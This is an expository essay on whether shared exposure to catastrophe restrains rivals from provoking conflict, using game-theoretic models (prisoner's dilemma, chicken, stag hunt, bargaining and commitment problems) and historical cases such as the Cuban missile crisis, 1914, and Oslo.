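# Whether shared exposure to catastrophe restrains rivals from provoking conflict

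## What does it mean for rivals to share exposure to a catastrophe?

Rivals share exposure to a catastrophe when each would suffer a severe loss if it occurred, whoever caused it. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position in October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought them close to nuclear war. Jervis (1978) recounts in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to withdraw the missiles, he also assured President Kennedy that Moscow knew it could not attack the United States successfully, so Kennedy had no reason to strike first.

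Fear of a shared disaster may well have helped end the Cuban missile crisis, but it had not stopped the Soviet Union from putting missiles in Cuba. Shared danger restrains some rivals, but restrains others too late or not at all. Explaining this difference is a task for economics and political science as much as for military strategy, because merchants, banks and firms can be in the same position as states.

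Rivals here are parties that can gain at one another's expense. A provocation is an act that benefits the party that does it and raises the chance of a conflict or disaster that harms all. Restraint means giving up the gain from a provocation, or stopping someone else from provoking. This sense of "provocation" is wider than the everyday one because it doesn't require hostile intent. For example, a firm that skips a safety check to release its product sooner provokes its competitors if an accident would ruin the whole industry.

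### How a provocation leads to ruin

The most familiar way rivals come to share exposure to a catastrophe is through retaliation. The victim hits back, the other side answers, and the exchange grows until both have lost more than the original quarrel was worth. The danger then depends on how the victim chooses to respond. An aggressor sees little risk if it expects the victim not to retaliate, but considerably more if the victim could do unacceptable damage even after absorbing an attack.

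A crisis can also escalate beyond anyone's control into a disaster that nobody chose. Jervis writes that most statesmen know that entering a war sets off events they can neither predict nor control: allies may desert them, neutrals may attack them, and a peace settlement may take away what they won. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, describes this idea's great influence on American thinking about nuclear weapons, but also cites Marc Trachtenberg's warning against treating such matters in the abstract.

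If one party's act sets off a hazard that strikes everybody, that party is harmed even if no one retaliates. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives the example of two tenants who share a duplex and both like candles. The builders may have used extremely flammable materials, and if they did, one candle in either apartment will burn down the whole house with everything the tenants own. Threats and promises between the tenants can change who lights a candle, but not how flammable the house is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms that face a hazard of this kind.

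### Three games

Game theorists describe such situations with payoff tables. In the tables here, two rivals, A and B, each choose restraint or provocation. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B provokes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A provokes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by provoking and 3 by restraint. If B provokes, A gets 1 by provoking and 0 by restraint. Provoking is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so we should expect both to provoke and get 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story of two arrested accomplices, each of whom does better by informing on the other. Mutual provocation is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. W. W. Norton's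 *A Primer on Game Theory* describes each side's strategy in an equilibrium as a best response to the other's. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either rival could get 5 by provoking instead.

Adding a shared loss of 11 that falls on both sides only if both provoke changes one cell and turns the game into chicken. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other to see who swerves.

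| Chicken | B restrains itself | B provokes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A provokes | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

A still prefers to provoke if B will hold back, but if B is going to provoke, A does better to give way. The table therefore has two equilibria in which one side provokes and the other yields, and the payoffs don't determine which side yields. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random and provokes one time in six, so they collide in one of every 36 encounters on average. A heavier loss from collision lowers these odds but never brings them to zero.

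Jervis describes this shift from the prisoner's dilemma to chicken and is wary of it. When conflict would badly hurt both sides, both have an interest in avoiding a breakdown, but either can gain by convincing the other that it will not back down, if need be by pretending not to understand the danger. His example is the French and British entente of the 1840s, which collapsed partly because decision makers in each country felt safe working against the other's interests, since they thought the other side had too much to lose by destroying the relationship.

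The result is different if a provocation by either side causes the loss, as with the candles. We can model this by subtracting 4 from both sides' payoffs in every cell of the original prisoner's dilemma where at least one side provokes.

| Stag hunt | B restrains itself | B provokes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| A provokes | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

Each side's best reply is now to match what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual provocation are both equilibria, and both sides prefer mutual restraint. This is the stag hunt, named after a fable of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to run after a hare in case the others do. A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to provoke. With these numbers, A should hold back unless it thinks that chance is greater than two in three. Other stag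 hunts require more trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version in which a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3, and a failed stag hunt nothing. A hunter who thinks his partner is only 50% likely to stay expects 2 from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, so he chases the hare, even though both hunters would rather have the stag.

### When the rivals meet again

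These predictions hold for a single encounter. If rivals expect to meet again, the threat of future punishment can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B both hold back until one of them provokes, after which both provoke forever. The side that provokes first gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the chance of another round, which game theorists call the shadow of the future, is always at least one half, the expected losses are at least as large as the gain, so neither side profits from provoking first. A milder strategy, tit for tat, starts with restraint and then copies the other side's last move. It can also sustain restraint when the chance of another round is high enough.

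Repetition makes peace possible without making it likely, because long-repeated play has many equilibria, including perpetual provocation (a result known as the folk theorem). If both sides know which round is the last, a strictly rational player provokes in that round, since no punishment can follow, and by the same reasoning provokes in every earlier round, though real people seldom reason that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when two players of tit for tat each have a small chance of error, a single slip starts a long run of alternating retaliation, and over time they do no better than if they chose at random. With the payoffs above, they average 2.25 a round instead of 3. A catastrophe that destroys the players also ends the game and leaves nobody to carry out the punishment, so repeated play is better at restraining the small provocations that come before a disaster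 than at restraining the last one.

### Added risk

A party holds back from provoking a rival if the added risk of catastrophe, multiplied by the party's own loss from it, exceeds its gain from provoking. The added risk is how much the provocation raises the probability of catastrophe, not the total probability.

Suppose a party would gain 5 by provoking a rival and lose 1,000 in the catastrophe. If provoking raises the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the added expected loss is 10, which exceeds the gain and is reason enough for restraint. If it raises the probability by only 0.1 points, the added expected loss is 1, which is too small to justify restraint. Restraint therefore depends on the added risk as well as the size of the catastrophe. A catastrophe ten times worse would restrain the party in the second case, but not if the added risk also fell to 0.01 points, because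 the added expected loss would again be 1. A high total risk does not add to restraint. If the chance of war is already 20% for reasons the party cannot influence, it faces an expected loss of 200 whether or not it provokes, so that loss does not affect its choice.

The same numbers show how a prisoner's dilemma comes about. Let two rivals each have this choice, and let their risks add up.

| Added risk of each provocation | Expected loss to each side per provocation | What each side gets if both provoke | Result |
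|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Both provoke and are better off for it |
| 0.3% | 3 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1% | 10 | 5 − 20 = −15 | Both hold back, whatever the other does |

In the middle row, each side counts the 3 it loses from its own act and ignores the 3 its rival loses. Conitzer finds this pattern in a game where each side decides whether to have an AI system start designing its own successors. A side that goes ahead gains 1 but causes expected damage r to each side. At r = 1/4, going ahead is good for both. At r = 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2, neither side should go ahead, whatever the other does.

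Conitzer then drops the assumption that the risks add up. Suppose instead that the house either is flammable or isn't, so a second candle adds no risk to the first. With r still at 3/2, the game becomes a stag hunt. If one tenant leaves his candles unlit, the other does best to leave his unlit too. But if one has already lit a candle, the other can enjoy the light of his own without adding to the danger. Conitzer thinks the truth about AI probably lies somewhere between the two assumptions. He also finds it odd that the tenants would end up in the bad equilibrium, where both light candles, since leaving them unlit seems the natural default. His best explanation is that the tenants got used to lighting tiny, harmless candles and kept up the habit when only large ones were for sale.

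Research on climate treaties, a quite different field, offers a check on this reasoning. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) shows in theory that if countries know exactly which threshold triggers a catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs, a treaty can easily coordinate them to stay on the safe side. This result holds even if they are uncertain how bad the catastrophe would be, but coordination normally collapses if they are uncertain where the threshold lies. The experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* point the same way. The condition on added risk suggests why. A country that crosses a known threshold turns safety into disaster by its own act, but if the threshold is unknown, each country's step adds only a little to the danger, so countries are again tempted to take it.

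Both quantities in the condition are measured from the decision maker's point of view. A government may expect the population to bear the loss. Jervis points out that when a foreign conflict has welcome effects at home, they offset some of the loss and make cooperation harder. Decision makers also act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. A leader who wrongly believes that provoking a rival adds no risk will do it as readily as one who believes this correctly.

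### Inferring the cause from the peace

Two exposed rivals may keep the peace for reasons other than their shared exposure. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, advises that when states cooperate, an observer should first suspect that none of them had anything to gain from doing otherwise. A state may leave its neighbour alone, for example, because the neighbour's territory is poor in raw materials, expensive to garrison and full of people who would be hard to absorb. A court, a regulator or a stronger power may also punish whoever provokes, and although no such authority stands above states, allies can partly fill that role. Or one side may hold back because it is too weak to provoke with any hope of success and fears its own defeat rather than the shared catastrophe.

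A case from 1976 shows how hard it is to tell whether economic ties restrain a state or whether it has other reasons to avoid conflict. Ethiopia wanted guarantees that the Territory of Afars and Issas, the French colony that is now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the Territory replied that Ethiopia "already had the best possible guarantee in the railroad" between them, which brought in revenue the Territory could not do without. Jervis cites the reply as an example of peaceful exchange discouraging conflict, and it may be one. But a tiny territory beside a much larger neighbour had reason to be careful with or without a railway, and it may have had no wish to join such an alliance.

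Better evidence would come from comparing the same rivals before and after their exposure or added risk changed, provided they had the same quarrel and roughly the same strength. Records of what leaders considered when they held back would also be better evidence. War between exposed rivals is no easier to interpret. Oye recommends asking first whether there was any outcome that both sides preferred to fighting. Even if there was one, they may have failed to agree on it. Exposure may also have prevented several earlier wars between them, and prevented wars leave far less trace in the record than one that broke out.

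## Why do rivals fight when both expect to lose by it?

If war would harm both sides, there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats why rivals fight anyway as the central puzzle about war. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will harm them, so they could agree on something close to the likely result and avoid the losses. The lack of a higher authority to stop states from fighting doesn't explain why they fail to find such a bargain, and neither does each side's expectation that it will gain more than it loses.

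### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B have to divide a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 20 in the war, whoever wins. A can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from war, and B can expect 40 − 20 = 20. Every division that gives A between 40 and 80 leaves both sides better off than fighting. Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range. Its width, 40, is the sum of the two sides' war losses, so a war with greater losses leaves more room for a deal.

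If war does 1,000 in damage to each side, A can expect −940 from it and B −960. A side that got none of the prize would still do better than by fighting, so both sides prefer any division to war. But these numbers don't favour a 60–40 split over a 90–10 split. Whichever side can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand can ask for everything, and the other will give in. Each side therefore has a lot to gain by convincing the other that it won't yield, as in the game of chicken.

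The rivals may also pressure each other by means short of full catastrophe. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models two states in dispute over something neither considers worth a deliberate nuclear war. They may still be willing to fight a conventional war over it, and that war could become nuclear.

### Not knowing how much the other side minds war

A side that makes a demand may not know how much the other side would accept. In Fearon's model, A makes a single demand and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose war costs A 20, and A knows only that it costs B between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely. A can safely demand 60, because B can expect at most 40 from war. Each point A demands above 60 gains it a point if B accepts, but raises the chance of refusal by 2.5 percentage points. A does best by demanding 70, which carries a 25% risk of war and gives A 62.5 on average.

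How far a larger loss reduces this risk depends on whether A knows how heavily the loss would weigh on B.

| Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B, as far as A knows | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 to 40 | 70 | 25% |
| 30 | 10 to 50 | 70 | 0% |
| 40 | 0 to 80 | 80 | 25% |
| 200 | 0 to 400 | 100 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0 to 4,000 | 100 | 1% |

An extra loss of 10 to each side removes the risk of fighting if A is sure that B would feel it. Doubling both sides' costs along with A's uncertainty makes A demand more and leaves the risk at 25%. With much larger losses, A already demands the whole prize and can't ask for more, so the risk falls but doesn't disappear.

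A cannot learn how much B minds war by asking, because B would do best to say that it is ready to fight whether or not this is true. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its troops, and this can itself bring war closer. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to bluster whatever it really intended.

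Countries may also have good reason to hide their strength. Fearon writes that Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese might have won concessions by correcting the Russians' estimate, but the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

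According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions for war, including private information, are necessary but not sufficient, and explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

War can also break out between rivals who know everything about each other if one can't credibly promise not to exploit a later advantage. This is a commitment problem, and it arises most clearly when one side is growing stronger.

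Suppose A and B divide a prize of 100 every year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. A has a 20% chance of winning a war this year but an 80% chance from next year. War costs each side 100. By fighting now, B can expect 700 (80% of 1,000, less 100). Both sides would prefer a deal that gave B 75 a year, since B would get 750 in all and A would get 250 instead of the 100 it can expect from war. But next year A could break the deal. B would then have to settle for 80 over the remaining nine years, because that is all it could expect from fighting (20% of 900, less 100). Even if A handed over this year's entire prize, B would end up with only 180, so B attacks now.

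B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it also fears a later attack. A larger shared loss from war makes attacking less attractive to B, though it doesn't make A's promise more believable. Once the loss exceeds 700, B, the declining side, does better to keep the peace, taking 100 this year and whatever A leaves it afterwards, which may be nothing.

Fearon finds this motive in Germany's fear of Russia's growing army before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise not to use its new strength to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon doubts this fear produced the war by itself, though it probably made Berlin more willing to risk one. Similarly, in 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more. The rising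 side can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals take some as compensation.

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. In the first example, whichever side got nothing would fight, because A can expect 40 from war and B can expect 20. If war cost 1,000, neither would fight. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, because rivals can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. For example, A and B could agree to draw lots for the throne, but if war cost only 20, the loser of the draw would still prefer to fight.

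### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A commitment problem also arises if each side would do better by attacking first. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning a prize of 100 if it attacks first, but a 40% chance if B does. If each side would lose 15 in a war, A will accept peace only if it gets at least 65, and B only if it gets at least 45, which adds up to more than the prize. If each would lose 25, they need only 55 and 35, so a deal is possible. The larger loss helps here because it falls on both sides equally, whoever attacks first.

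A first strike may reduce the attacker's losses, for example by destroying some of the rival's weapons. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two players who both want peace might still attack because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. The answer depends on how much each would lose by attacking needlessly compared with waiting too long.

Suppose each side gets 10 if both hold back. If only one strikes, it gets 5 and its victim gets −100. If both strike, each gets −50. Striking is therefore 5 worse than holding back if the rival holds back, but 50 better if the rival strikes. Holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than ten times as likely to hold back as to strike, which means the suspected chance of a strike must be below 1 in 11.

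| Loss to a side that waits and suffers a strike | Loss to each if both strike | Damage averted by striking | Hold back if the suspected chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1 in 101 (1%) |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | No limit: always hold back |

Multiplying both losses by ten lowers the limit from about 9% to about 1%. So a greater catastrophe makes peace more fragile if striking first averts the same share of the damage. The limit falls because a first strike then averts more damage, not because the catastrophe is larger. If the losses are 1,000 and 950, the limit is the same as with 100 and 50, and if a first strike averts nothing, suspicion gives no reason to attack.

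Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the general rule behind these limits. He assumes that each side has some basic probability of attacking without good reason, through irrationality or accident, and that both sides know these probabilities. Contrary to intuition, the fears of two sides that calculate do not gradually reinforce each other. If either side's basic probability is above the limit, both attack at once. If both are below it, each can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, and the danger stays where it was. With the payoffs in his example, a basic probability of 20% on each side gives neither a reason to attack out of fear, but 80% on each side leads both to attack.

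Each side's fear increases the other's if they act out of nervousness or depend on imperfect warning systems. A side that is more afraid of attack will act on weaker evidence, so it is more likely to mistake a seagull for an enemy plane and launch by accident. Its rival then has reason to act on weaker evidence too. A side may therefore gain by visibly reducing its ability to launch a surprise attack. Schelling compares such rivals to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

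Fearon is sceptical that fear of being struck first causes many wars, because two states that would both rather hold back ought to be able to tell each other so. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. Fearon thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other causes of war more dangerous. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identifies four general conditions under which peace is completely stable despite an advantage to striking first. Reassurance is harder if the two sides see the situation differently. In *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk*, more weapons always help to keep the peace if both sides have the same information, but can make peace either easier or harder to sustain if their information differs.

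### The security dilemma

A state that arms out of fear may look to its rival like one preparing to attack. This is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that the dilemma gives a rational basis to the "spiral model", in which two states that want only security end up as competitors and may even go to war.

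Jervis argues that rivals are more likely to cooperate if a side loses little when its cooperation is exploited, and if both lose a lot when neither cooperates. A greater catastrophe can raise both losses at once, and the first increase discourages cooperation while the second encourages it. In the table above, the danger comes from how much more a side loses by waiting while the other strikes than by striking too. Jervis expects the dilemma to be milder where defence has the advantage over attack, and where a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

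Fearon objects that insecurity alone doesn't explain war. If a state foresees that its new weapons will provoke an attack, it has good reason to offer a bargain instead. If it doesn't foresee the attack, the problem is miscalculation, and we still need to know why the two sides couldn't correct it by talking.

### Leaders who do not bear the loss

The discussion so far has treated each country as a single decision maker, but leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) measures this bias by dividing the leader's share of the gains by his share of the losses. An unbiased leader has a ratio of one. A ruler who keeps much of the plunder, or wins power and glory, has a higher ratio. A democratic leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a ratio below one.

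In one example, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country can expect to gain 20 and lose 30, for a net loss of 10. But a leader with a bias above 1.5 would still choose war. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased, the unbiased leader can prevent war by paying the biased one 10. If both have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent it.

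A biased leader may start even a ruinous war. If the war cost each country 50 instead of 10, the winner would end up with 90 and the loser with 10, so even the winner would be poorer than before. A leader with a bias of 10 would still attack, because he would count the expected gain of 20 as 200, which exceeds the expected loss of 70.

Jackson and Morelli find that two unbiased leaders never go to war if they can make payments and binding promises to each other. They suggest that this is why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders tend to be less biased. Yet citizens may prefer a biased leader, because he can extract payments from other countries. In their example, the country with the more aggressive leader gains without fighting. If countries choose their leaders before they know how much they could gain from war, this preference can lead to a war that neither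 population wants.

The previous section's condition on added risk must change in the same way. A decision maker holds back from a provocation if the added risk, multiplied by his own share of the loss, exceeds his own share of the gain. In the earlier example, where a provocation brings a gain of 5 and an added expected loss of 10, the country should hold back, but its leader may still go ahead if his share of the gain exceeds his share of the expected loss.

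| Leader's share of the gain | Leader's share of the loss | Leader's gain | Leader's added expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 1 | Holds back |
| 20% | 5% | 1 | 0.5 | Provokes |
| 20% | 0% | 1 | 0 | Provokes, however great the catastrophe |

A catastrophe ten times worse would restrain the leader who bears 5% of the loss if he still bore 5% of it, but his share may be smaller. A leader can lose his office and his life only once, so his own loss may be much the same whether the catastrophe destroys one city or ten.

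### Overconfidence, honour and misperception

The bargaining model assumes that decision makers estimate their chances sensibly, but real leaders often don't. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If A and B are each certain of winning the prize of 100, and war costs each of them 20, each expects 80 from fighting, and no division can satisfy both. Fearon suspects that faulty reasoning explains more of these disagreements than secret information does. A rational leader who saw an adversary stand firm in a crisis would begin to doubt his own chances, but Fearon knows of no clear case of this in the diplomatic record.

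If the shared loss is large enough, overconfidence about winning doesn't make war look worthwhile. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war over a prize worth 100. Even a side certain of victory would expect to end up 900 worse off. Overconfidence can make war look worthwhile only if a leader also underestimates the loss, for example by believing that the war will stay small or that a first strike will disarm the enemy.

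Honour changes what the parties want rather than what they believe. A leader who finds it humiliating to give way might count the humiliation as a loss of 100, on top of whatever he concedes. That could easily lead to a war with losses of 20, but not to one with losses of 1,000. Shared exposure does not restrain a leader who would rather see his country destroyed than submit, or who enjoys gambling with its survival. Fearon doubts that there have been many such gamblers, though he allows that Hitler may have been one. Some wars that appear to be fought for honour may be calculated, as when a small nation fights a war it expects to lose in order to show future aggressors that it is hard to subdue.

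Misjudging a rival's intentions is more dangerous, because the same mistake can have worse consequences when the potential catastrophe is greater. Suppose the true chance that a rival will attack is 0.5%, but a nervous government puts it at 2%. With losses of 100 and 50, the government holds back, because 2% is well below the 9% limit above which it would strike first. With losses of 1,000 and 500, the limit falls to about 1%, so the government strikes first at a rival that would almost certainly have left it alone.

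## How can a group stop its own members from provoking the other side?

Even when nearly all of a group's members want peace, a few can start a conflict. If each of 1,000 members has a 0.1% chance of committing a serious provocation in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the other side has the same number of members, each with the same 0.1% chance, the chance of a provocation from either side is about 86%. To reduce its own risk to 10%, the first group would have to make each member about ten times less likely to commit a provocation.

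### Members who want a conflict

Some provocations are calculated. In September 2000 Ariel Sharon, then leader of Israel's opposition, made a symbolic visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which helped spark the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström ask how such an act can push two sides towards a fight even when everyone knows what the provocateur wants.

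In their model, the leaders of A and B each choose between a hawkish and a dovish action. Acting hawkishly has a cost that only the leader himself knows. It brings an advantage if the rival is dovish, whereas a dovish leader suffers a loss if the rival is hawkish. Here are the best replies of a leader whose cost is 4:

| Advantage of a hawk over a dove | Loss to a dove facing a hawk | Best reply to a dovish rival | Best reply to a hawkish rival |
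|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Dovish (0 rather than −2) | Hawkish (−4 rather than −6) |
| 6 | 2 | Hawkish (2 rather than 0) | Dovish (−2 rather than −4) |

A hawkish act makes the other side fight when the loss is larger than the advantage, as in the stag hunt, and back down when the advantage is larger, as in chicken.

Now suppose A has an extremist who knows his leader's mind and can make a public gesture. He wants his own leader to be hawkish and B's to be dovish. With the payoffs in the first row, he gains from a gesture that alarms B only if it tips a wavering leader of A into hawkishness. B's leader understands this, so he reads the gesture as a sign that A is about to turn hawkish, and he prepares to fight. A's leader expects this and does the same. The extremist makes leaders of every type worse off, even those who would have been hawkish anyway, because they too would rather face a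 dovish rival. His silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A's leader is not a waverer. Waverers would have chosen peace if left alone, so B becomes more suspicious than if A had no extremist.

With the payoffs in the second row, the same extremist is powerless, because alarming B would only make A's leader back down. But a pacifist can hold a peace rally that emboldens B, which leads A's leader to back down.

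The two leaders would gain by agreeing to ignore provocations, but each wants the other to be dovish whatever he plans to do himself, so neither can infer the other's intentions from an appeal for calm. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak. Baliga and Sjöström point to Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis.

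A provocateur's power depends on how much each side would lose in a conflict. Baliga and Sjostrom (2020), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that hawkish behavior by one side provokes the same from the other if conflict would bring small losses and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise it makes the other side back down. The prospect of heavy shared losses should therefore weaken provocateurs, but it can also tempt each side to press new demands, as in the game of chicken.

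India and Pakistan fit this less well. In December 2001 militants sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence agency, attacked the Indian Parliament. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, which eased pressure on the extremists the ISI supported. Both sides acted hawkishly even though a war between two nuclear powers would have been ruinous, perhaps because mobilising would do them much less harm than fighting.

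Extremists can also undermine the trust between moderates on opposing sides. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, argue that extremist violence exploits the uncertainty between the groups trying to negotiate. After an attack, one side can't tell whether the moderates on the other side were unable to prevent it or didn't want to. The Palestinian group Hamas launched a series of attacks in April 1994, a month before Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed an agreement in Cairo, but failed to stop the talks. Only 35% of Israelis then believed that the PLO could control terrorism even after taking over Gaza and Jericho, so they learned little from the attacks about what the PLO intended. By the same reasoning, when a group controls its members well, outsiders will be quicker to see bad faith if a member still provokes the other side.

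Sabotage is one of several aims such violence can have. Kydd and Walter (2006), in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, list provocation and spoiling among five strategies, and warn that a response suited to one may be wrong for another. Extremists may also get too much blame when peace fails. LSE's *Book Review* (2013) of Eric Budd's study of the Oslo peace process largely accepts his case that the process broke down because of unequal power, vague agreements and moderates' own ambivalence.

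Israel's negotiators at Oslo expected the PLO to "deal with Hamas" because it had a clear interest in doing so. According to Ben-Dror and Flamer's *Missing the Spoiler*, the talks never went into detail about how it would do this. A group's interest in restraining its extremists is not enough if nobody in the group has a reason to act on it.

### Two ways to keep the peace between groups

*Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin 1996) shows how individuals can come to have such a reason. In the model, people from two groups are repeatedly paired at random, sometimes with a member of their own group and sometimes with a member of the other. Each meeting is a prisoner's dilemma, such as a trade in which either party can cheat.

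As before, two honest traders get 3 each, two cheats get 1 each, and when a cheat meets an honest trader, the cheat gets 5 and the honest trader gets 0. Suppose that 20% of meetings are between members of different groups and that after each round there is a 90% chance of another.

Members of a group know one another and how each has behaved, so someone who cheats soon gets a bad name among his own people. But they can't tell members of the other group apart. Someone cheated by an outsider knows which group the cheat belongs to but not who he is, and so can't single him out later. Fearon and Laitin find essentially two ways to keep people honest under these conditions.

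The first is a **spiral equilibrium**. Everyone expects that if one person cheats an outsider, members of the two groups will cheat each other whenever they meet from then on. The cheater gains 2 at once but loses 2 in every later meeting with an outsider. He can expect nine more rounds on average, and 20% of them, or 1.8, will be with outsiders. He would therefore lose 3.6, so he does better to stay honest. The threat works only if at least one meeting in nine is with an outsider, because otherwise the expected loss is smaller than the gain.

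The second is an **in-group policing equilibrium**. The victim's group ignores the offence and goes on dealing honestly. The offender's own people identify him and cheat him in the next round, and he must accept this punishment or be punished again. He loses 3 if he is cheated, but there is only a 90% chance of another round and an 80% chance that he meets one of his own people in it. His expected loss is therefore 2.16, slightly more than the 2 he gained from the offence. His fellow members are willing to punish him because they gain by cheating him. Members of the victim's group have no reason to retaliate, because their own group would then punish them.

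A group can police its members only if they deal with each other often enough. In this case, at least 74% of all meetings must be within the group. If the punishment lasts three rounds, 27% is enough to deter a first offence, but a member who has just begun a long punishment has less to lose by offending again.

The two arrangements look the same as long as nobody offends, but they differ greatly once somebody does.

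| | Spiral equilibrium | In-group policing equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Who punishes | Members of both groups, by cheating all outsiders | The offender's own group |
| What people must be able to observe | The offender's group | The offender himself |
| Share of meetings it needs | At least 11% between groups | At least 74% within the group |
| Cost of one offence with 1,000 people in each group | 800 a round until honest dealing resumes | 3 to the victim, up to 3 to the offender |

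Each round of a breakdown loses 800 in total, because 400 people meet an outsider and lose 2 apiece. The groups could agree to make peace again after a while, but with these payoffs the breakdown must last at least eight rounds to deter anyone, for a total loss of at least 6,400. Even an honest mistake, such as a late delivery that looks like fraud, can start a breakdown. If the two groups have an 86% chance of an incident each year, a peace that depends on fear of a spiral will break down in most years.

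Frequent mistakes also weaken the fear of breakdown. In a spiral equilibrium, a person who cheats when nobody else would have done so causes the breakdown alone, so he raises the risk almost as much as possible. But if there is already an 86% chance that someone else will cause a breakdown that year, he adds at most 14 percentage points, and he may decide to take his gain while he can. Policing doesn't have this weakness, because it punishes the offender whatever other people do.

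### How often ethnic groups fight

Fearon and Laitin compare the number of violent conflicts between ethnic groups with the number that could have occurred. Leeson, in *Cooperation and Conflict*, restates their counts:

| Region and period | Possible conflicts | Actual violence |
|---|---|---|
| Former Soviet Union, 1991–95 | Russians against the main nationality in 30 non-Russian republics | 3 republics |
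| Former Soviet Union outside Russia, 1991–95 | 45 ethnic groups in 14 republics | 2 groups |
| Africa, 1960–79 | All pairings of groups that could have fought | Close to 0% |

These figures are good evidence against the belief that different peoples living side by side under a weak state will eventually fight. They are much less useful for explaining why most don't. Many of the groups may have had no quarrel, and others may have feared the police or the army more than each other. Even if conflict is rare, a single one can kill hundreds of thousands of people.

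Leeson prefers a different explanation, that strangers earn trust by taking part in each other's customs. In the Kula Ring, a system of exchange among islanders off New Guinea, traders from different tribes gave each other ceremonial necklaces and armshells. A trader who failed to return a gift of equal value lost his reputation and with it the chance to trade. If outsiders can track individuals this way, they can punish a cheat themselves, and neither a spiral nor policing is necessary.

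Fearon and Laitin's historical examples help show that both of their mechanisms exist. They draw on the anthropologist Elizabeth Colson, who thought that some stateless peoples live peacefully because each person fears what a quarrel could lead to, which is the logic of a spiral equilibrium. They also draw on histories of Jewish communities in the Russian and Ottoman empires, where communal leaders had authority over their own members and good reason to fear that one man's offence would bring reprisals on everyone. They also cite I. M. Lewis's work on Somali herders, which describes groups of kinsmen who jointly pay compensation when one of them kills an outsider and therefore have a direct interest in one another's behaviour. But examples chosen to illustrate a theory can't show how common each arrangement is.

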